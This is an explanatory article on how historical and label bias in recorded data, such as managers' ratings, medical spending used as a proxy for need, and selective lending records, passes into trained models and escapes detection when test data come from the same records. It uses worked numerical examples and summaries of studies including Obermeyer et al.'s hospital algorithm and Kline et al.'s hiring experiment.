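# How historical bias in recorded data passes through a machine-learning pipeline into the evaluation that judges it

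## What historical bias is and how a model is built and tested

In machine learning, historical bias is an inequality in the world that enters a dataset even when the people compiling it sample and measure accurately. A machine-learning program derives its rules from past examples, and examples about people mostly come from records of what institutions did, such as whom an employer hired, what it paid them, or whom the police arrested. If women earned less than men in the years a payroll file covers, an accurate file contains that gap, and a model trained on the file will tend to predict lower pay for women.

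*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) calls historical bias "a normative concern with the world as it is", one that remains even with perfect sampling. Its example is an image search for "CEO". Women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so results showing 5% women would match the facts, but people could still object that they reinforce a stereotype. That objection is about values, so the data cannot settle it. Google had by then changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

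Historical bias is hard to detect because the records used to train a model usually also supply its test data. If the model reproduces an old inequality from those records, its predictions match the test answers and are scored as accurate.

### From records to decisions

In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) follow an imaginary loan-approval system through the usual stages. A team first decides which people the data should cover, for example everyone in one state who has applied for a loan, and gathers records on some of them. From each record it picks features, the facts the model will receive as input, such as income, occupation and debt history. It also picks a label, the outcome the model will learn to predict, such as whether the person repaid an earlier loan.

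The label matters more than any single feature. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, explains that a biased definition of the label always biases the predictions relative to what the user meant to predict, while bias in other variables may not. The recorded label is the outcome written in the data, while the intended label is the quality the user cares about, which often nobody has observed.

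How far a label diverges from the outcome it stands for depends on the case. A clerk can record almost perfectly whether a defendant appeared in court, but not whether the defendant committed another crime. Developers therefore use arrests as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, and discriminatory policing then distorts the label. An employer who wants to predict "good employees" might use performance reviews, which reflect any prejudice the managers had. Sales figures look more objective, but customers may respond better to some salespeople than to others.

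Next the team divides its records. In Suresh and Guttag's example, 600 of the 1,000 records are for training, 100 for validation and 300 for the final test. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and the recorded labels. The team may train several models and keep the one that does best on the validation records. It then scores the chosen model on the test records, which it has not used until this point. The model typically outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the team sets a threshold above which the number means "approve".

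Once the lender starts to use the model, loan officers use its output to decide who gets a loan, and the applicants' later histories become new records. Those records may train the next version, so a gap can persist through retraining.

### Training and test data from the same records

The held-back records are used to detect memorisation. A flexible model could in effect store the 600 training answers and then fail on everyone else, which is called overfitting. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants repeatedly scored their models against the same held-out data, to study whether such reuse leads to overfitting. But splitting the data does not protect against an error that appears in both portions.

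Splitting data into training and test sets is an old and nearly universal practice. TIMIT, a speech dataset first released as a prototype in December 1988, already had this split, according to *fairness and machine learning* (2021), an earlier edition of the same textbook. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the split as the "one simple trick" the whole field depends on. Researchers can do anything they like with the training set, and they use the test set to rank the models. A benchmark is a test set that many researchers share. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that a new algorithm is now judged largely by whether it beats the best previous score on a benchmark.

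The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), a widely used dataset, holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census database, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* describes a random split, with two thirds for training (32,561 people) and one third for testing (16,281). Random assignment makes the two portions alike, so any pay gap in the 1994 records appears in both at about the same size.

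Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whence Is A Model Fair?* that the usual split assumes training and test data share a distribution, so the test data probably share the bias too. They note that few studies comment on this. They also question the assumption that future data will look the same. Some of the bias may come from causes that will not recur, such as a "bad legacy", and in that case a model scores better on the test for reproducing bias that future data will not contain.

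Repeating the split does not help, because all the data still comes from the same records. In cross-validation, researchers divide the data into several parts and test the model on each part in turn after training it on the others. *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (2020) calls this the dominant method of evaluation in research papers, ahead of experiments and of true out-of-sample tests on separately gathered data. Even new data would help only if something about the recording had changed, because another year of ratings from the same prejudiced managers would agree with the old ones.

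All of this depends on the habit of treating the recorded label as the truth. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that developers assume historical data encode the "ground truth" of a task, and warns that bias in those data can pass to the model "with a false claim of fairness".

### Seven sources of harm

"The data are biased" can refer to several problems that need different fixes. Suresh and Guttag (2021) distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage at which each arises. The examples in the table are theirs.

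| Source | Where it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | In the world, before anyone collects data | Numerical representations of words, learned from news and web text, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | In the choice of whom or what the data cover | About 45% of the photographs in the image dataset ImageNet come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India |
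| Measurement bias | In the choice and recording of features and labels | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | In fitting one model to groups that differ | General language tools misread the tweets of gang-involved young people in Chicago, where an aggressive phrase may be a local rapper's lyric |
| Learning bias | In the choice of what training optimises | Shrinking a model to save space costs it most on rare kinds of example |
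| Evaluation bias | In the choice of benchmark and score | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks |
| Deployment bias | In the use of the finished model | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence |

Adding more data can help tell some of these apart. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She suspects the data has too few examples of women who had heart attacks, and when she adds more, the model improves, so the problem was representation. Her colleague builds a model that rates job candidates from their résumés, using human ratings as the labels, and it seldom rates women as suitable. He adds many more women to the data, but nothing changes. His problem was measurement, since the new ratings came from the same source as the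 old.

Evidence from real datasets supports this. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias, in which recorded labels differ from the intended ones more for one group than for others, had a major effect on fairness across a range of models, datasets and metrics. Adding more people from disadvantaged groups to the training data, a popular remedy, was often unlikely to improve fairness meaningfully. The paper recommends saving such data for evaluation instead.

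Label bias is one kind of measurement bias. Historical bias is different because it would remain even if the measurements were perfect. If police could record every crime without error, the record might still contain more crime in poor neighbourhoods, for reasons that go back generations, and a model would reproduce that pattern. Adding data from the same population would not remove it. Suresh and Guttag suggest that a team might counter historical bias by deliberately over- or under-sampling, so that the training data no longer mirror the world, whereas measurement bias calls for better features and labels.

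Selection bias occurs when the people included in a dataset do not represent the population on which the model will be used. Suresh and Guttag's "representation bias" is slightly broader. It also covers groups that are small even in a perfectly drawn sample, such as pregnant women among adults aged 18 to 40, because a model has fewer examples of them to learn from.

Evaluation bias, in Suresh and Guttag's narrow sense, occurs when a benchmark does not represent the people the model will be used on. The face benchmarks had this problem, which better sampling could fix. A test set that represents the population exactly has no evaluation bias in this sense, but it can still contain historical bias because it reproduces the population's inequalities. Suresh and Guttag also note that evaluation bias gets worse when the benchmark has historical or measurement bias.

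A researcher can set these quantities one at a time in artificial data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) does this with separate settings, from 0 to 9, for historical and measurement bias. When every bias is set to zero, the model satisfies all the group fairness criteria in the study. Real records have no such settings, and a gap in them may come from several of the seven sources at once.

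### How researchers score a model

For a model that sorts people into two classes, Y is the recorded label, with 1 for the favourable outcome ("suitable") and 0 for the other, and Ŷ is the model's prediction. Comparing the two over a test set gives four counts: true positives (TP), where both are 1; true negatives (TN), where both are 0; false positives (FP), where Ŷ is 1 and Y is 0; and false negatives (FN), where Ŷ is 0 and Y is 1.

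Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label:

P(Ŷ = Y) = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

The true positive rate is the share of people with a favourable label whom the model also predicts favourably:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) = TP / (TP + FN)

The false positive rate is the share of people with an unfavourable label whom the model predicts favourably all the same:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) = FP / (FP + TN)

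A useless model can still have high accuracy. *Classification*, another chapter of the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook, gives the example of a classifier that always predicts that no traffic death will occur. It is nearly always right about any one person but has no value for assessing risk. The chapter also warns of a common confusion about the word "positive", which in lending and criminal justice often means the bad outcome, such as default. In that case, a false positive is the error that hurts the applicant.

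Two further measures compare groups. Write G for the group a person belongs to. Demographic parity holds when the model gives favourable predictions at the same rate in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Equalised odds holds when the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The formula for equalised odds includes the label Y, unlike the formula for demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalised odds partly for that reason, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and accepting unqualified people in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each. They also objected that when the true outcome is more common in one group, demographic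 parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Equalised odds always allows a perfect predictor, because if Ŷ equals Y for everyone, the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in each group.

That argument is sound if Y is, as Hardt and colleagues assume, the "true outcome", such as whether a borrower defaulted. If Y is a recorded label that reflects past injustice, the same guarantee covers a model that reproduces the injustice perfectly. *Classification* concedes that equalised odds against an inadequate label "does no good", and that where people cannot agree on an adequate one, it may be right to suspend the use of supervised learning, which trains models on labels.

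Researchers often report the size of the gap between groups instead of a pass or a fail. Peng and colleagues use the difference between the groups' favourable prediction rates, the difference between their true positive rates, and the "average odds difference", which is the mean of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. This average can hide a disparity, because a positive gap in one rate can cancel a negative gap in the other.

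### An example with two groups

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In each group, 500 were qualified for the job. Managers marked every applicant as suitable or unsuitable. They marked all 500 qualified applicants in group A as suitable, but only 350 of the 500 in group B. They marked every unqualified applicant as unsuitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
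|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified (intended label) | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded as suitable (recorded label) | 500 | 350 |
| Qualified but recorded as unsuitable | 0 | 150 |
| Recorded rate of suitability | 50% | 35% |

Of the 2,000 labels, 150 (7.5%) are wrong. All the errors are in group B and in the same direction. There is no selection bias, because the groups are the same size and everyone who applied is in the file. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) uses the term "labeling bias" for this pattern, the systematic mislabelling of a subgroup.

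Whether the 15-point gap in the managers' ratings also counts as historical bias depends on what the employer takes the label to mean. As a record of how these managers rated people, the ratings are accurate, and the gap is historical bias because it reflects real unequal treatment. Suresh and Guttag class human hiring ratings as a source of measurement bias because they are a poor proxy for qualification. That problem arises when the employer treats the ratings as a record of who could do the job.

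An employer with real files would have the row of recorded labels but not the row above it. A random split would not expose the problem either, because about 30% of the qualified B applicants in the test set would be labelled "unsuitable", just as in the training set. If a model recognised those applicants as qualified, each of those predictions would be scored as wrong.

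## How unequal pay, schooling and treatment become data

In the example of the two groups, a gap entered the file because managers marked qualified applicants as unsuitable. A gap can also enter when a file accurately records unequal circumstances, uses a proxy for something nobody measured, or leaves out people whom an earlier decision turned away. These files may look much the same, but they need different remedies.

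### A real gap, recorded accurately

Women earn less than men on average. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses this gap as its example of historical bias, and attributes it to long-lasting social barriers rather than to intrinsic differences between the sexes. Even if a lender records applicants' salaries accurately, a model that approves people partly on income will approve fewer women.

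Accurate records can pass on a disadvantage. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example from lending in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. If employers discriminate against people with disabilities, those people have more trouble repaying a loan. The bank then records their missed payments correctly, but its file contains nothing about the employers.

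The same is true of qualifications. Suppose worse schools leave one group with lower test scores at 18, and the scores correctly measure what the applicants know. Whether this gap counts as bias depends on a moral assumption, even among people who accept all the data. The thesis distinguishes between the abilities people could have developed, those they did develop, and the measurements of those developed abilities. Someone who believes the groups started with equal potential will see the gap in developed ability as the result of unfair treatment, while someone who takes developed ability as the proper basis for selection will see a legitimate difference.

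Predictions that use such differences can add to them. The thesis cites Austria's public employment service, which used an algorithm to score job seekers on their employment prospects. The algorithm gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support programmes.

### A past decision recorded as merit

Many personnel files record that a company interviewed, hired or promoted someone but contain no direct measure of ability. A developer may treat those decisions as if they measured it. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) uses the term "human labeling bias" for cases where people systematically judge a group less favourably than the quality being judged warrants.

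This is hard to prove from the file alone, because the rejected applicants may have been weaker in ways the file doesn't record. In a correspondence experiment, researchers avoid this problem by sending employers fictitious applications with randomly assigned names, so the groups are equally qualified on average.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran an experiment of this kind at 108 large companies, mostly from the Fortune 500, which together employed about 15 million people. At each company they sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different US county. Each vacancy received up to eight applications, sent in pairs, with a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively white name on the other. The researchers assigned schools, work histories and other résumé details independently of the names, then recorded whether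 the employer tried to reach the applicant within 30 days.

Kline and colleagues sent 83,643 job applications. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was still 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other résumé features, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names. Earlier US experiments had found larger proportional gaps, and one meta-analysis put the advantage of white applicants at 36%. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less. The applications in their study also had an unusually high contact rate overall.

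The racial gap in contacts varied widely between companies. The fifth of firms that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. These companies were especially common in the auto sector, general merchandise and restaurants. Gaps were much smaller at firms that made their calls from a few central phone numbers. They varied little with the outside company that ran a firm's hiring website, so screening software probably does not explain the differences between firms.

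For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but the standard deviation across companies was 2.7 percentage points, larger than the 1.9 points for race. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women. These gaps would largely cancel out in the pooled records of all 108 firms, but a model trained on one firm's records would learn that firm's preference.

The experiment covers only the first step of hiring, and it cannot separate dislike of a group from beliefs about its productivity. Either motive would produce the same label. If these companies recorded "contacted" as "suitable", they would label white applicants suitable more often, even though the résumés were equivalent. A simple comparison of selection rates might not flag this gap. Under the US four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate invites scrutiny, and here the ratio is about 92%.

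### Spending recorded as need

Developers often use a proxy because an organisation already collects it. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex health needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited.

For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to a commercial algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, which outside researchers rarely get. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

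The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at a given score. To estimate the effect on admission, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share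 of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The bias almost vanished when the scores were compared with spending. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm predicted spending, as its developers had trained it to do, so a test against that label would have found little wrong.

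Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from care if they lack transport or childcare or can't leave work. Distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may also contribute to the gap. Comparing average spending would not have revealed it, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

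Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in their label, using a random two thirds of the same data for training and the rest for testing. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, and its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group. Both models' shares of Black patients were well below the 46.5% in the earlier simulation, which sorted patients by their actual health rather than by a prediction of it.

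Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and selection by predicted chronic conditions within the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the algorithm's seller as Optum, a health services company, and reported that it was working with the researchers. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The company and the researchers built a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which cut one measure of bias by 86%. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives 84%. It also quotes Optum calling the researchers'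 conclusion "misleading", because cost was one of many elements used to choose patients and the doctor's expertise mattered most. The enrolment figures weaken that defence, at least for the one hospital in the study.

The case has since become a standard test for research on labels. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have accepted cost as a reliable, well-measured variable. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tried to detect the bias with little data. The study took a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and labelled them in turn by total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. It reports that its method could identify the least biased of the three labels from this sample. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen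 sink* examines how the choice of input variables matters in the same programme when the label is biased.

A label can also measure the right quantity but be less accurate for one group. Li and colleagues give the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin. The devices missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained to predict oximeter readings would therefore learn from less accurate labels for Black patients.

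### People missing because of an earlier decision

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer can review only the work of people it hired. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. The records may be correct for everyone in them and still be misleading, because past decisions determined whom they include.

Suppose a bank had 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In each group 400 were strong, 400 middling and 200 weak, and applicants of the same strength were equally likely to repay. Loan officers accepted strong and middling applicants from A, but only strong ones from B.

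| | Would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 strong applicants | 95% | Accepted | Accepted |
| 400 middling applicants | 75% | Accepted | Refused |
| 200 weak applicants | 40% | Refused | Refused |
| Borrowers on record | | 800 | 400 |
| Recorded repayment rate | | 85% | 95% |

The groups are equally creditworthy, but the records make group B look safer because the officers discriminated against it by holding its applicants to a higher standard. Looking safer in the records does not help the applicants they refused. Of the 400 middling applicants in group B, 300 would have repaid, but none of them has a repayment label because they never received loans.

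Test records held out from this file also contain no middling applicants from group B, so a model could reject every such applicant without lowering its test accuracy.

The bank could train a model that ignores group membership and applies what it learned from middling applicants in group A to those in group B. This works here because applicants of the same strength repay at the same rate in both groups. If middling applicants in group B repaid at a different rate, the model would be wrong about them, and the bank could not detect the error from its records. Alternatively, the bank could mark everyone it refused as a bad risk, but it would then be treating its officers' past decisions as facts about the applicants.

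Leaving some members of a group out of a dataset can also make the group look worse. In one simulation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* keeps mainly those members of a disadvantaged group who have the fewest resources. According to the thesis, a skewed sample like this can be enough to produce unequal decisions, and the resulting correlations can closely resemble those from historical bias.

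### Why a real gap and a mismeasured outcome look alike

The thesis uses artificial data to compare real gaps with measurement errors. In its lending example, women have a lower recorded repayment rate than men. Women may actually repay less often, for instance because they earn less. Or bank clerks may give men more time to pay, so more men are recorded as having repaid although they are no more creditworthy.

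Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let M be the part of a person's creditworthiness that comes from resources and circumstances unrelated to sex. S is the person's true creditworthiness, and N is random variation. In simplified form, a real gap of size β gives:

S = M − βA + N

The bank records "repaid" if S is above a threshold. If the gap comes from the clerks instead, S has no term for sex, but the bank records the outcome from a distorted score P:

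S = M + N

P = S − βA + N′ = M − βA + N + N′

Apart from N′, the extra noise from measurement, the recorded score has the same formula in both cases, so the labels can show the same gap. The equations differ only in whether β is part of the true outcome or of how it is recorded, and the bank never sees the true outcome separately. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which adapts this way of generating data, treats the two kinds of label bias as mathematically equivalent and represents both with one parameter. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses a closely related model for loans, with salary and city zone among the variables.

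A remedy can nevertheless succeed in one case and fail in the other. The thesis trained a random forest model on each artificial dataset and tried several corrections, including removing group membership from the inputs and setting different thresholds for the groups to equalise their acceptance rates. It ran the same comparison for college admissions, where either the groups' skills differed or test scores understated one group's skills.

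| What causes the gap | Removing group membership | Equalising acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' skills really differ | No effect | Works, but accuracy falls as the gap grows |
| Test scores understate one group's skills | Creates unfairness and lowers accuracy | Removes the gaps between groups |
| Repayment really differs | Equalises acceptance rates | Works, but accuracy falls as the gap grows |
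| Repayment records understate one group | Removes the bias | Removes the bias |

Hiding applicants' group from an admissions model does not remove the effect of a real difference in skills between groups, because the test scores still reflect it. If the scores understate one group's skills, hiding the group does harm, because the model cannot learn that the same score indicates more skill in that group and adjust for it.

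In the lending simulation, hiding gender from the model corrected for mismeasured repayment because the other input, income, was free of bias, so the model had no way to reproduce the clerks' favouritism. Most of the other corrections failed because they equalised error rates measured against the recorded label. A bank that used them could conclude from its own data that its model was fair and accurate when it was neither. Equalising acceptance rates does not use the label, but its complete success also depended on the simulation lowering every woman's score by the same amount. According to the thesis, it would work less well if the distortion varied with other characteristics.

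If the clerks caused the gap by applying different deadlines, the bank can go back and record repayment against the same deadline for everyone. If women repay less often because they earn less, new records will show the same gap. The bank must then decide whether to accept more risk for the sake of equal access. Closing the gap itself would require more equal pay.

A developer therefore needs evidence from outside the file to choose a remedy. Li and colleagues write that label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone". Kline and colleagues got that evidence by assigning names at random, and Obermeyer and colleagues got it from diagnoses and laboratory results. For the bank, a log of when each clerk extended a deadline might be enough.

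## What training does with a biased record

Training adjusts a model until its predictions differ from the recorded labels as little as possible. Suppose 100 applicants have identical features and managers recorded 65 of them as suitable. The model has to give all 100 the same number, q. If each error costs its square, the total cost is

65(1 − q)² + 35q²

This is lowest at q = 0.65, the share of applicants the managers recorded as suitable. Log loss, another common penalty, has the same minimum. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the output for people with features x therefore approaches P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of a favourable recorded label. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the applicants were actually suitable.

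Ordinary training also tends to produce group calibration, where the outcome is equally common in each group among people with the same score, as Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt showed in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018). As a model's predictions approach the best possible, it gets closer to calibration and further from demographic parity and equalised odds. But the outcome here is the label the developers trained on, so a model can be well calibrated against managers' ratings and still score group B too low.

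### How the model inherits a shortfall

Write T for the intended label, so that T = 1 means an applicant really is qualified. Suppose managers marked a share v of group B's qualified applicants as unsuitable, regardless of their features, and never marked an unqualified applicant as suitable. An applicant from group B then has a favourable label only if the applicant is qualified and the managers recognised it:

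P(Y = 1 | x, B) = P(T = 1 | x, B) × P(Y = 1 | T = 1, x, B) = (1 − v) × P(T = 1 | x, B)

In the two-group example, managers marked down 150 of the 500 qualified applicants in group B. That makes v = 0.3, so every learned probability in group B is 70% of the true one.

Elkan and Noto (2008) proved this relationship in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* while working on a database of proteins. The database listed only some of the proteins that belonged in it, so an unlisted protein might still belong, just as an applicant whom managers marked as unsuitable might be suitable. Multiplying every probability by the same constant leaves the order unchanged, so the model still ranks group B's applicants correctly against each other. The right cut-off for them falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × (1 − v), or 0.35 here. No applicant from group B can have a learned probability above 0.7,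 however strong the application.

The ranking may change if the managers' errors depend on an applicant's features. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) replaces the constant with a function of x in this case, and gives the example of patients whose income affects whether they see a doctor and get a diagnosis. Suppose two applicants from group B have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, but managers recognise only 50% of qualified people like the first and 90% of those like the second. The learned probabilities are 0.40 and 0.63, so the weaker applicant ranks higher.

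### How a cut-off amplifies it

So far the model has only copied the shortfall, but the shortfall can grow when an employer turns the model's probabilities into decisions. The results below use v = 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.5.

| True probability of being qualified | Learned for group A | Learned for group B | Decision for A | Decision for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.63 | Accept | Accept |
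| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.525 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.455 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.385 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Reject | Reject |

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and every applicant has a 0.65 probability of being qualified. Managers record 650 applicants in group A as suitable but only 455 in group B, which is 30% fewer. A model trained to minimise error on these records accepts everyone in group A and nobody in group B, because rejecting all of group B matches 545 of the recorded labels, while accepting them all would match only 455. Measured against who was really qualified, rejecting all of group B is right for 350 people, while accepting them all would be right for 650.

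*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) analyses this jump in general and proves that a fairness constraint can sometimes prevent it. In the paper's setup, a share 1 − η of the people the best possible rule accepts from group B are qualified, and managers mark down a share v of qualified applicants. The error-minimising model rejects everyone in group B once (1 − η)(1 − v) falls below one half. If 65% of the people the rule accepts are qualified, this happens when managers mark down more than about 23% of the qualified applicants. If the features identify qualified people perfectly, it takes more than 50%. Below 50%, a model with such features removes the bias. With v = 0.3, for example, every qualified applicant in group B has a learned probability of 0.7 and clears the cut-off.

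The cut-off also depends on what mistakes cost. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study a firm that gains u₊ from accepting a qualified person and loses u₋ from accepting an unqualified one. The firm's best cut-off is u₋ / (u₊ + u₋). If a default costs a lender four times what a good loan earns, the cut-off is 0.8, and with v = 0.3 the lender approves nobody in group B. At a cut-off of 0.4, the lender accepts the applicants with a true probability of 0.65 in both groups. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that underestimating group B raises the score its members need, leaves decisions about group A unchanged and lowers the firm's profit. If group B is small, though, the firm loses little and has less reason to correct its data.

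Amplification also appears in real data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used records from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They labelled COMPAS scores of six to ten as high risk and trained a logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, to predict that label. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be labelled high risk in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the classifier's predictions. Because the labels came from COMPAS scores, the experiment measures how the classifier amplifies a disparity in another model's ratings.

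Cofone and Khern-am-nuai expect the same from any model trained to maximise accuracy on a biased outcome. That seems too strong, because in the examples above a lower cut-off or more informative features can shrink the gap. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that the effect tended to grow with the bias in the training data, but also depended on the model's capacity, the size of the training set and the stage of training. Models with too few parameters could amplify bias more than large ones.

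Some amplification comes from differences in group size. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show mathematically how standard training can favour the majority's patterns and neglect features that matter only for the minority. Amplification can also occur when groups are balanced. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025), researchers trained a model to outline structures in medical images. The age groups were balanced but the labels had a known age bias, and the disparity still grew.

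### Why deleting the group variable often fails

An employer might try to prevent all this by removing group membership from the inputs. The model then has one estimate for everyone with the same remaining features. If those features predict qualification equally well in both groups, the estimate is

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(T = 1 | x) × [1 − v × P(B | x)]

The penalty now depends on P(B | x), the probability that someone with these features belongs to group B. Suppose the 2,000 applicants, all with a true probability of 0.65, come from two colleges of equal size. Group B makes up 90% of the applicants from the first college and group A 90% of those from the second. The learned probabilities are:

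First college: 0.9 × 0.455 + 0.1 × 0.65 ≈ 0.47

Second college: 0.1 × 0.455 + 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.63

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model rejects everyone from the first college and accepts everyone from the second. It accepts 90% of group A and 10% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.11, compared with 0.70 in the managers' records. It also rejects 100 people from group A because they went to the first college.

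Real applications contain many such clues. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which could range from 4 to 20, as the truth. Then they added about b points to each man's score and subtracted about b from each woman's, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and left out gender.

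The embeddings contained it anyway. A model could tell men from women with an AUC of 99.6%, meaning that it ranked a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman 99.6% of the time. Chance would be 50%. Isley and colleagues derive how much of the label bias reaches the predictions:

gap in predictions = gap with unbiased labels + 2b × (change in the estimated probability of being male)

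The last term is the change from replacing an application's female names, pronouns and similar cues with male ones. It was 0.91, so the model inherited nearly all the bias. When b reached 2.5 and the programme admitted the top 20%, the share of women fell to almost zero. The admitted class also had lower true scores, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women. Removing the names, pronouns and other cues before making the embeddings still left enough information to identify gender with an AUC of 81.3%.

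Deletion works if the remaining features carry no information about the group. In the college example, if each college had equal numbers of applicants from both groups, the model would learn a probability of about 0.55 for every applicant and accept them all. Deletion can also work when the proxy is too weak to push anyone below the cut-off, which here means that group B makes up less than about 77% of a college's applicants. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* likewise found that flipped labels did less harm in datasets with weak proxies. Isley and colleagues came close to removing information about gender by replacing the embeddings with 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant. These measures identified gender with an AUC of only 61.7%, and changing the gender cues barely affected the predictions.

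Sometimes deleting a proxy also improves predictions of the intended label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* gives a condition for this, assuming the model's predictions are linear in the proxy: among people who are alike on the other features, the proxy is correlated with the recorded label in one direction and with the intended label in the other. For example, if two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again but may have committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Including the neighbourhood would then improve predictions of arrests but worsen predictions of crime.

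The paper also tested the idea on a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' hospital data. One model predicted medical spending from 150 variables, while a simpler one used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The simpler model found more patients with high medical needs at every programme size, and enrolled more Black patients. To check the condition properly, developers need to know how a variable relates to the intended label, which they usually have to assume.

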